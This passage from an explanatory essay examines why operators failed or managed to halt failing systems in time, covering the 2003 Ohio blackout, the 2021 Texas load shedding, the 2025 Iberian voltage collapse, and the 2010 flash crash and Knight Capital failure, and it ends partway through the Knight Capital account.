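| 15:32 | Second major line fails | They saw voltages fall, but blamed someone else's system | 34 |
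| 15:41 | Third major line fails | They learned of it from AEP at 15:45 | 24 |
| About 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing | The shift supervisor told a manager they seemed to be losing the system | 21 |
| 15:56 | PJM calls to say Sammis-Star is overloaded | They could not confirm it | 10 |

The first three lines to fail were all within their emergency limits, the first at 44% of its limit. All three failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall.

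The alarm program had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running it failed. A backup server took over, inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their checks showed every program running, so they thought they had solved the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the operators about the failure, and they did not ask whether the alarms were working again.

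The operators at Three Mile Island had too many alarms but knew that the panel was no help, whereas FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. NERC, the industry body that writes the operating rules for North American grids, pointed out that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed during those 90 minutes. Their absence was therefore a warning sign, but people are bad at noticing that something has not happened. Several paper charts in the control room also drew flat lines while both servers were down, from 14:54 to 15:08 and again from 15:46 to 15:59, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone reported it.

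Most of the computer system still worked and kept collecting accurate data about the lines. Operators could have searched the displays by hand if they had known that the alarms had failed, but FirstEnergy had no equipment to detect an alarm failure. Such a check can be as simple as a program that sends a test alarm every minute and a separate buzzer that sounds if the test does not arrive.

Other people knew something was wrong and kept telephoning. AEP called again at 15:19 to say its own equipment had recorded the brief disconnection. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes, and warned at 15:46 that the plant would probably not stay connected much longer. A tree-trimming crew saw one of the lines hit a tree but reported the wrong line. The operator who received the report could see current flowing on the line they had named, so the report seemed mistaken.

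The operators also rarely told one another what they had heard. Two of them worked on opposite sides of a hallway, they kept separate handwritten logs, and the room had no wall map that would have made a missing line obvious. MISO, the regional organisation responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's grid, knew little more. Its computers registered the first line's failure as a change in some circuit breakers, and its staff did not realise until that evening that a line had failed.

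### Seven minutes of cascade

The Sammis-Star line was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that its relay disconnected it as if there were a short circuit. The relay was working as designed, and the line had not touched a tree. The disconnection cut the last major route for power from south-eastern Ohio to the north.

For about three minutes the grid stayed fairly steady while more lines failed one at a time. Then two large lines in western Ohio disconnected within eight seconds of each other, and power began to surge into Michigan from the east, through New York and Ontario. Starting at 16:10:36, the failures spread through western Ohio and Michigan within seconds. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

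FirstEnergy's operators had had an hour since the first line failed, but operators further away, in New York and Ontario, had only about 100 seconds. Flows there were normal until about 16:09:05, and the north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid at 16:10:45. That was too little time for manual switching, as in the Iberian blackout of 2025.

Automatic equipment might have had slightly longer to act than people did. The Task Force concluded that load shedding could no longer avert the cascade once the Sammis-Star line had tripped. But its modelling suggested that automatic equipment in north-eastern Ohio, set to disconnect customers when the voltage dropped too far, might have acted by 16:09:06 and still relieved the overloads that followed. The two findings are compatible because FirstEnergy had not installed any such equipment, and the time left to stop a cascade depends partly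 on what equipment is already in place.

Some parts of Ohio did have equipment that sheds load when the grid's *frequency* falls, which happens when generators cannot keep up with demand. This equipment did not help because the region had enough power, and the problem was delivering it. The frequency across the eastern grid rose slightly when Sammis-Star failed.

### How much to cut, where and by when

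The investigators used a computer model to estimate what load shedding around Cleveland and Akron would have achieved. They measured voltage at the Star substation, where 95% of the normal level was the safe minimum.

| When the cut takes effect | Size of cut | Voltage at Star | Load on the threatened line, as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15:41 | 500 MW | rises from 91.7% to 95.6% | falls from 91% to 87% |
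| Before 15:41 | 1,000 MW | rises from 91.7% to 96.6% | falls from 91% to 81% |
| Before 16:05:57 | 1,500 MW | rises from 90.8% to 95.9% | falls from 120% to 101% |

The threatened line in the first two rows is the third one to fail. Shedding load early might not have saved it, since it had already hit the tree below it and was about to do so again. But the modelling indicated that load shedding at that stage would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service later. After 15:41 the amount of load that had to be shed rose quickly, because each lost line pushed more current onto the others. Even so, the Task Force concluded that a timely and sufficient cut would have kept the blackout within northern Ohio.

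The figure of 1,500 MW is an estimate, though its order of magnitude is probably right. NERC complained that the region's data on demand were inaccurate, which made the afternoon's events hard to simulate. A cut that leaves a line at 101% of its limit also has no margin for error.

The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand. If we count only the megawatts lost, the rule from the resin plant, *p* × *L* > *C*, implies that cutting 1,500 MW was worthwhile if the chance of a wide blackout was above 2.4%. An early cut of 500 MW was worthwhile if the chance was above 0.8%. Both thresholds are probably too high, because operators can restore customers fairly quickly after a controlled cut, whereas parts of the United States waited four days for power after the blackout.

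Operators also had to cut demand in the right place. At 15:35 AEP noticed that the third line was overloaded and asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW reduction in long-distance power sales, a standard remedy. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the staff spent time checking why AEP needed so much. The procedure usually took 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, but the line failed in six. According to the Task Force, even an instant reduction would have done little, because most of the power on that line was going to local customers. Only cutting off customers around Cleveland would have relieved the line.

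After the blackout, NERC ordered FirstEnergy to develop the ability to shed 1,500 MW in the area within ten minutes of an instruction. With that ability on the day, its operators would have had to start shedding load by 15:55:57. The supervisor who thought at about 15:45 that they were losing the system would have had about 11 minutes to decide. PJM's warning about Sammis-Star at 15:56 would have come just too late.

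### Why nobody gave the order

According to the Task Force, NERC's policies gave operators at FirstEnergy the authority and the responsibility to cut off customers, including those with a right to uninterrupted supply, if the grid's security required it. FirstEnergy's own written procedures for low voltages and overloaded lines included adjusting generators and disconnecting customers.

Those procedures did not require a diagnosis either. Operators could respond to low voltages and overloaded lines without knowing about the trees or the stalled software. The symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island are similar in this way. The grid procedures failed because the operators did not see the symptoms, or saw some of them and thought they belonged to another company's grid. Operators who stop a system before the cause is known still need to know what state it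 is in.

A NERC rule should have prompted action much earlier. After the first line failed, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to rearrange its grid so that no single further failure would push a line past its emergency limit. Such a rule helps buy time because it requires operators to act while the grid is still working. But FirstEnergy's operators did not know the first line had failed, and they did not run the computer analysis that would have shown how vulnerable the grid was. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so even operators who followed the rule could still have been rearranging the grid when it happened.

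From about 15:45 the operators knew enough to be alarmed, but they had no quick way to cut demand. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control. Its plan for cutting demand was designed for electricity shortages, which develop slowly, and relied on sending staff to switch groups of customers off and on in turn. The operators began sending people to substations at 15:48, but mainly to find out what was happening. Crews probably could not have disconnected 1,500 MW by hand in the time left.

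The operators may not have considered cutting demand. They had never experienced a major disturbance or trained for one on a simulator, and they never formally declared an emergency. The investigators describe no moment when someone proposed a cut and someone else refused, so there is little evidence that reluctance played a part.

The operators did reject a different kind of halt, which was to shut down and restart the whole control system. The computer staff discussed this after learning of the alarm failure at 15:42. The operators decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and they would have had even less information during the restart. Their decision was reasonable, and a restart might not have finished in time anyway. The same restart fixed the alarms early the next morning, and it would have carried little risk at 14:15.

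The operators' lack of knowledge is therefore enough to explain why they didn't cut demand before about 15:45, and a lack of equipment probably explains most of their inaction after that. The blackout did not test whether they were willing to cut off a city. That willingness matters more once a company has repaired its alarms and installed remote switches, because the decision then rests on one person at a desk.

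### Shielding the operator who cuts the power

In Recommendation 8, the Task Force asked legislators and regulators to protect operators, whether companies or individuals, from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines. It also asked them to declare publicly that shedding load in this way is not a sign of operator failure. The Task Force thought operators might otherwise hesitate for fear of being sued or punished.

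A successful power cut prevents the blackout that would have justified it, so the public sees only that someone deliberately turned off their electricity. An operator who does nothing can blame the blackout on trees. On aircraft carriers, a sailor who halts flight operations is protected even if the halt proves unnecessary. The protection for grid operators is narrower and covers only those who follow guidelines. Some limit is fair, since a needless power cut harms people who had no say in it, while an aircraft that goes around usually loses only time and fuel. But this limit leaves operators least protected in emergencies that the guidelines don't cover.

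The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) listed no new law providing this protection. Some U.S. state regulators had said informally that existing protection was adequate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, was willing to consider limits on liability in individual companies' terms of service. Canadian provinces and territories reported that their existing laws and terms of service were sufficient. The Task Force decided that no further action was necessary, but added that if the protection was meant to cover all operators, this should be stated in a NERC standard.

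An informal opinion from a regulator is not much comfort to someone deciding whether to black out a city. Limits in a company's terms of service mainly protect the company, and do nothing for an operator whose manager is angry about the complaints. The Task Force warned that retaliation could strongly deter operators from shedding load in time, but it named no measure to prevent retaliation.

### Rules on who must act and what acts automatically

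Recommendation 20 was that NERC define normal, alert and emergency conditions, and make clear who had to do what in each. This was unclear even in the inquiry's own report, which says in one place that coordinators such as MISO had the authority to order load shedding, and in another that MISO was hampered by a lack of clear authority. An "alert" state also lets operators prepare for a cut before they are sure they need one.

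NERC missed the deadline of June 2004. Two years later it was still testing the definitions, and the regional coordinators were cautious because they thought simple labels would hide important details. In November 2015, FERC's *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards* (2015) approved rules that defined operating responsibilities more precisely.

By then Congress had also made reliability standards compulsory, through a 2005 law. Under the present rule, NERC's *Transmission Operations*, each transmission operator "shall act" to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. NERC classes a failure to act by coordinators such as MISO as a severe violation, with no milder category. Both duties apply even when the cause of the trouble is unknown.

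This partly corrects the incentives, because doing nothing can now bring a penalty too. But a "transmission operator" in these rules is a company, so the person in the control room benefits only if the company passes on its authority and supports people who use it.

NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-003-2* (2010) also required companies to have plans for manual load shedding and to be able to carry them out in a time "adequate for responding to the emergency". It set no fixed time limit like FirstEnergy's ten minutes, so each company had to work out how fast its own grid could fail.

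Recommendation 21 called for better use of automatic protection. NERC was to consider adding equipment that sheds load when voltage falls, but it was also to restrain relays like the one on Sammis-Star, which can endanger the grid by disconnecting the single line they protect. Such relays disconnected many of the lines that failed in the first five minutes of the cascade, which made it spread faster and further.

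NERC reviewed relay settings quickly, covering almost 11,000 line ends by July 2005, and then extended the review to another 20,000 to 30,000 on lower-voltage lines. In 2006 it asked regions to plan for automatic load shedding wherever regional studies showed it would help. FERC's *Order No. 818* (2015) approved a standard for such schemes and a new one for emergency operations.

### Texas, 2021: an order that worked at a terrible price

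Operators did cut demand in February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri froze power stations and gas wells in Texas. *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*, by Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's rules there, describes the cut as the largest controlled one of its kind in American history.

Generators were failing while demand for heating was near a record. In the early hours of 15 February, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to disconnect customers. The frequency, normally 60 hertz, still fell below 59.4 and stayed there for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, more generators could have disconnected automatically to prevent damage, and the whole grid might have collapsed. The cuts restored the frequency before then, and eventually reached about 20,000 MW.

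ERCOT avoided a total blackout, which could have taken weeks to repair. But the cuts were too large for many utilities to rotate among customers as planned, and some homes had no heating for days. Some cuts also hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. Texas later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Load shedding was still the right decision that night, because a total blackout would have been worse for everyone. The harm occurred largely because the shortage lasted so long and because utilities had not worked out beforehand which customers they must not disconnect.

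NERC revised its emergency standard in response. According to Texas RE, the version adopted in February 2024 has stricter requirements, covers more companies and brings automatic load shedding into the same plans as manual cuts. The two need coordinating because automatic equipment cannot shed customers whom an operator has already disconnected manually.

Many Texans sued. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that ERCOT had sovereign immunity, the protection that government bodies have from lawsuits. This gave ERCOT stronger protection than Recommendation 8 had proposed, and it did not depend on following approved guidelines. The immunity did not extend to the utilities that had carried out ERCOT's orders.

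## The Iberian blackout of 2025: a collapse faster than manual switching

At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, a transformer near Granada shut down and cut several wind and solar plants off from the Spanish grid. Twenty-seven seconds later, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal had collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, the staff of Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, knew something was wrong and had been dealing with disturbances for half an hour. They had equipment in reserve that could have lowered the rising voltage, but they had to connect it by hand, and the grid collapsed before they did.

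ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. The voltage in Spain rose, rather than falling as it had in Ohio, and this made some of the usual remedies harmful.

### How high voltage spreads

Voltage is a little like the pressure in a gas pipe (pv magazine, *An uncomfortable truth*, 2026). If the voltage goes too high or too low, power plants and transformers disconnect themselves to avoid damage. Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which does no useful work but which motors and transformers need to run. Too little reactive power lowers the voltage, and too much raises it (Intereconomía, *Red Eléctrica, responsable de control de tensión, según la Aelec*, 2025).

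Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so the voltage can rise when less electricity is flowing. Operators can lower it with a *shunt reactor*, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. Engineers call this equipment *static* because it does not adjust itself; an operator or an automatic control has to switch it on or off. A generator with *dynamic* voltage control adjusts how much reactive power it absorbs as the voltage changes.

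In April 2025 Spain required dynamic voltage control only from gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so a solar plant that cut its output by half also absorbed half as much reactive power. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute, calls this arrangement unusual. Almost all other grids with a lot of renewable power had abandoned it ten to twenty years earlier.

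The disconnection at the Granada transformer shows how losing some plants caused others to disconnect. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the plants behind the transformer were supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When they disconnected, that absorption stopped and the lines that had carried their electricity became less loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, which went from just under 418 kilovolts (kV) to 424 kV at the nearest high-voltage substation. The higher voltage made other plants disconnect, and the reactive power they had been absorbing raised it further.

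The first event in this chain is odd, because 418 kV was well within Spain's limit of 435 kV. Red Eléctrica inferred that the voltage was too high only on the plants' side of the transformer. Such transformers adjust the voltage ratio between their two sides in steps, and this one was probably still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. According to EPRI, they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, and some voltages that day rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

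### Remedies that used up the margin

Voltages had been unusually variable since about nine in the morning. Between 11:04 and 11:09 they jumped by about 30 kV at some substations, and two transformers that supply the railways disconnected. Red Eléctrica later called this a possible prelude to what happened elsewhere, but maintained that at noon no one could have predicted the collapse.

At 12:03, power began to surge back and forth across the Iberian grid about once every 1.6 seconds. This oscillation lasted nearly five minutes and pulled voltages down to 375 kV in places. From 12:19 to 12:22 there was a slower oscillation, with Spain and Portugal swinging against the rest of Europe about once every five seconds. Large oscillations can break a grid apart, so operators in Spain and France followed an agreed plan to *damp* them (make them die away), but each measure had a drawback that appeared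 later.

| What the operators did | Why | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnected power lines | To tie distant parts of the grid together more firmly | More lines shared the load, which raised the voltage |
| Cut exports to France and Portugal | To reduce the flow over long distances | Lines carried less, and solar plants that cut their output absorbed less reactive power |
| Disconnected shunt reactors | To lift the low voltages during the oscillations | Less equipment was holding the voltage down |
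| Fixed the direct-current link at 1,000 MW towards France | To stop its flow from following the swings | Spain went on exporting while its own grid was collapsing |

The export cuts did more harm than necessary. Red Eléctrica made them through its normal balancing market, which selects the cheapest offers to reduce output. Most of these offers came from solar plants in the south, far from the French border, so the cuts reduced the load on many lines at once.

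The operators were treating a symptom before they knew its cause, much as nuclear crews do under their post-1979 procedures. Red Eléctrica's later analysis traced the first oscillation to a probable fault in the controls of one solar plant in Badajoz, which was producing about 250 MW at the time. Disconnecting that plant might have stopped the oscillation with far less disturbance to the grid. But the operators had no quick way to find it, and waiting while the oscillation grew would have been a serious risk.

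ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the inquiry's findings, judged that the measures did damp the oscillations. EPRI was more doubtful, because it estimated that damping during the oscillations was close to zero. That estimate shows how weak the grid was at the time, but it is weaker evidence of whether the measures helped afterwards. EPRI's better argument is that oscillations kept returning that morning, so the operators had not removed their cause.

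By 12:22 the swings had stopped and voltages were climbing. The operators started to reconnect the reactors they had taken out.

### From two hours to nineteen seconds

How much time the operators had depends on which event counts as the first sign. The table puts the point of no return at 12:33:16, when plants near Badajoz disconnected, because everything else failed within the next eight seconds, but it may have come earlier.

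| Possible first sign | Time | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| First significant voltage swings | 10:30 | 2 h 3 min |
| Railway transformers disconnect | by 11:09 | 1 h 24 min |
| First large oscillation | 12:03 | 30 min |
| Second large oscillation | 12:19 | 14 min |
| Voltages start to climb | 12:22 | 11 min |
| Voltages rise quickly at many substations | 12:32:00 | 76 s |
| Granada transformer shuts down | 12:32:57 | 19 s |

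After 12:22, Red Eléctrica decided to start another gas plant in the south to help control the voltage. The fastest one available needed an hour and a half to start. To have it running by 12:33, the operators would have had to request it at about 11:03, just before the jump that disconnected the railway transformers. Hydroelectric plants start much faster, and EPRI pointed out that the public reports did not explain why nobody called on them.

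At 12:32:00 the operators saw voltages below 420 kV, well within the Spanish limit, but the voltages were rising abnormally fast. Large renewable plants had cut their output by about 500 MW, and some small rooftop solar systems, which Red Eléctrica could not monitor, were probably disconnecting because of high local voltage.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report, gives the rest of the sequence. The plants near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, removing 727 MW of generation, and another 928 MW disconnected over the next two seconds. At 12:33:19 generators in Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with those in the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21 and the direct-current link at 12:33:24.

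The collapse was too fast even for the official scale for classifying grid incidents. According to the panel's report in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds. The scale counts a high-voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the high voltage that caused the blackout did not officially count as one.

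### What an operator does to connect a reactor

At 12:32 the operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected. ENTSO-E found that they could not connect the rest in time because manual switching needs "processing time". Its briefing gives no figure for this time.

Operators spend most of that time deciding what to do. Before sending a command, they have to notice the voltage rise, judge whether it will continue, pick a reactor in the right area and consider whether connecting it will pull the voltage too low. According to EPRI, operators commonly wait between switches because transformers and customers' equipment take time to settle. Software can check whether the new arrangement is safe, but it typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, so its latest results are out of date after a burst of switching.

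The operators were already working fast. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, the operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on direct-current links, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace, they could have connected three reactors between 12:32:00 and 12:33:16 if they had recognised the danger immediately. If recognising it had taken a minute, they would not have had time to connect one.

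Seventy-six seconds would be ample time for a pilot rejecting a takeoff, who has a single prepared procedure to start. Red Eléctrica's operators had many separate switches to choose from, and the voltage they were watching was still within permitted limits. A single prepared command to connect all the spare reactors in the south might have been quick enough. But the operators had seen voltages of 375 kV a quarter of an hour earlier, and would have needed a good reason to risk lowering the voltage that far again.

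After the Granada shutdown, even a prepared command would probably have come too late. Bainbridge advised relying on automatic protection for failures that develop within seconds, and Spain had such protection.

### Load shedding against the wrong failure

As power plants disconnected, the grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz, and automatic equipment shed load in stages. At 49.5 hertz it disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, and at 49.3 hertz another 588 MW of pumps. At 49 hertz it began disconnecting industrial customers and neighbourhoods.

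ENTSO-E's experts confirmed that the equipment worked as its designers intended. But the underlying problem was high voltage, which caused the low frequency. Disconnecting customers, known as load shedding, reduces the load on the lines, so the voltage rises. More power plants then disconnect, and the frequency falls again. Red Eléctrica thought load shedding had spread the voltage problem from the south to the northern half of the country.

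Load shedding may have sped up the collapse but probably did not cause it, since Spain was already falling out of step with the European grid when the shedding began. The panel's simulations indicated that more *inertia*, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have prevented the collapse, because Spain would still have fallen out of step.

Cutting off customers could have contained the Ohio blackout, but in Spain it would have raised a voltage that was already too high. Shutting down power plants would also have raised the voltage, so neither of the obvious ways to stop part of a grid would have been safe. An operator can avoid this mistake without a full diagnosis, because one reading shows whether voltage is high or low, but the automatic equipment was measuring only frequency.

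A more drastic measure would be to disconnect the affected region to save the rest of the grid. EPRI considered this very risky and hard to design. Red Eléctrica said its protection systems could not do it, because Spain's power lines are too interconnected and nobody can know in advance which substations a disturbance will reach.

### Whose voltage control was missing

In its public account, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its reactors had operated correctly but, as static equipment, could not make up for dynamic control that generators had failed to provide. Its fuller report named three southern and central regions where the main generators absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and listed plants that disconnected even though the voltage where they joined the grid was within limits.

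The panel's findings support much of this. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time, and some plants had set their protection to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed. But the rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and generators faced no financial penalty for falling short.

The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. Their association, Aelec, whose members include Iberdrola and Endesa, told reporters that voltage control is the grid operator's job because only the operator sees the whole system. Aelec also objected to the 435 kV limit. Plants may disconnect at 440 kV, so operators in Spain have a margin of 5 kV, while those in countries that stay below 420 kV have 20 kV. Red Eléctrica replied that Spanish rules had set the limit since at least 1998, and that keeping the current grid below 420 kV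 would be very expensive and perhaps impossible.

EPRI also criticised the planning. One of two generators that Red Eléctrica had chosen to control voltage in the south-west dropped out the night before the blackout, and nobody replaced it. The number of large generators controlling voltage on 28 April was the lowest of the year. In recordings of control-room calls, Red Eléctrica's operators discussed the shortage in the south and said the market's order of dispatch, which favours cheaper plants, made it harder to get more help. They did not say whether they thought they had the authority to override it. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and Endesa supplied the recordings, so this is partly one side's evidence. It is still worth taking seriously, because operators who may override the market only in an emergency must first decide whether there is one.

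Red Eléctrica is right about the last minute, because a reactor that needs a human decision cannot replace a generator that responds automatically. The argument is weaker for the ten minutes before that. With more reactors connected, the voltage would have been lower when it began to rise, and the panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But connecting them all so soon after the oscillations would have been risky, since the voltage might have dropped again. Dynamic equipment avoids this choice because it can raise or lower the voltage as needed.

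The two sides do agree that the government and regulator took too long to let renewable plants control voltage. Red Eléctrica's proposed rule was still awaiting approval on the day of the blackout, and Aelec complained of a four-year wait.

### Automatic reactors, lower limits and earlier alarms

The panel published its recommendations in March 2026. Four of them bear directly on the operators' lack of time:

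- Grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically.
- Plans for emergencies should recognise fast changes in voltage as well as falling frequency.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as its neighbours do, and grid operators should hold larger reserves of reactive power.
- Alarms should warn operators of rapid voltage changes. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes this as part of planning for steep rises.

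These measures depend on one another. At the Granada substation the voltage was only 424 kV after the first shutdown, so an automatic switch set to act at Spain's 435 kV limit would not have acted there until the cascade was under way. A switch set at 420 kV could have acted with up to 19 seconds left. One that responded to how fast the voltage was rising might have acted even sooner.

France already uses automatic switching on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault, and EPRI credits this switching with helping to prevent a collapse. Poorly designed switching can push the voltage too far the other way, and a controller that reacted to every swing on 28 April would have switched constantly. A delay of several seconds would have filtered out the swings. A controller with that delay might well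 have disconnected reactors when average voltages fell, as the operators did, but it would also have reconnected them without waiting for operators to discuss it.

The panel's recommendations are voluntary. Red Eléctrica responded that it "did not fail" and that Spain had already carried out many of the recommendations or was doing so. The best-documented changes concern dynamic control more than the reactors.

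The quickest change was to run the grid more cautiously. El Español's *Red Eléctrica y el blindaje para evitar apagones* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica has kept more gas and nuclear plants available since the blackout, which wastes more renewable power. Red Eléctrica put the cost at €666 million. The total cost of adjusting the market's plans to keep the grid safe rose by 49% in 2025, to €3.77 billion. This approach is expensive, but it saves time because a gas plant that is already running does not need 90 minutes' notice.

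Renewable plants should eventually do more to control voltage. Spain's regulator changed the rule on voltage control on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. About 50 plants with a capacity of 4.4 GW were controlling voltage by March 2026, according to infoLibre's *Las plantas fotovoltaicas comienzan ya a regular la tensión de la red*. Acosta (2026) reported in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* that the approved capacity had reached 15 GW at the end of October, or 46% of the 32.5 GW that could take part. Solar companies complain that the payment of €1 per unit of reactive energy does not cover the cost of providing the service at night. They calculate that gas plants get more than €100.

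Red Eléctrica is also building eight synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that generate no electricity but automatically absorb or supply reactive power. Xataka's *España está construyendo gigantes que no producen electricidad* puts the cost at about €100 million each, which consumers will pay through their bills.

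## The flash crash and Knight Capital: trading pauses and kill switches

Spain's grid collapsed before its operators could switch on the reactors by hand, but in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a Chicago futures exchange had an automatic stop. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell about 9% that afternoon and rebounded within minutes. The rebound began just after the exchange's computer had paused trading in one futures contract for five seconds. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop for a faulty program. In about 45 minutes, while staff looked for the fault, the program made trades that cost the firm over $460 million.

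Stopping a market usually does less harm than stopping a power grid or an aircraft. While an exchange is closed, nobody can trade on it at a bad price, and it can reopen with an auction. Closing it still carries some risk, because investors cannot sell what they own and prices on other markets keep moving, but it is usually safe enough for a few minutes.

### The crash and the five-second pause

The crash began in the E-mini, a contract traded in Chicago whose price follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together and reported their results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

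At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute. The program then tries to sell 2,700 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very fast and rarely hold anything for long, buy these and resell them to one another. Trading rises to 60,000 contracts a minute and the program doubles its sales to 5,400, even though no more people want to keep the contracts than before.

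Those figures are invented, but high-frequency traders did pass contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the joint report's count for the worst seconds, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 and had 40,000 left to sell. At that moment Stop Logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), paused trading. It guards against chains of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic acts when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than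 6 index points, roughly half a percent.

For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied at once and soon began to rise, even though the large program went on selling until about 2:51. The pause had given buyers time to respond. Low prices might have attracted them a few seconds later anyway, and one event cannot rule that out, but the timing is good evidence that the pause helped.

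Individual shares had no such protection, and many of their worst trades came after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

A market-wide trading halt did exist, but the Dow had to fall 10% to trigger it. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their industry advisers, sets out the rules of the time, under which a 10% fall could not stop trading after 2:30 p.m. The large sale started at 2:32 p.m., so a 10% fall would not have triggered the halt.

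### Rival explanations of the crash

Investigators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and others have disputed parts of it. The joint report gives the large sale a central role in the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce when the sale began.

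Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the large seller never placed orders that would execute immediately. That would mean the program waited for buyers rather than pushing the price down to find them. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that about half of the program's orders were meant to execute immediately and the rest waited for buyers. The same study suggests that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down.

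The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini account and found that these traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings make it unlikely that high-frequency traders started the crash by suddenly changing how they traded, but their ordinary trading could still have made it worse. The joint report drew on an early version of this work, so the two are not independent.

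In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Sarao later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, but it is still uncertain how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Stop Logic would have paused trading under any of these explanations. It measured how far the next trades would move the price, so no one at the exchange had to know who was selling or why.

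### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent them on to exchanges, in smaller pieces where necessary. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
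2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work.

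Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. After the first email, staff had 89 minutes to find the missing update or keep SMARS switched off before the market opened at 9:30 and money was at risk.

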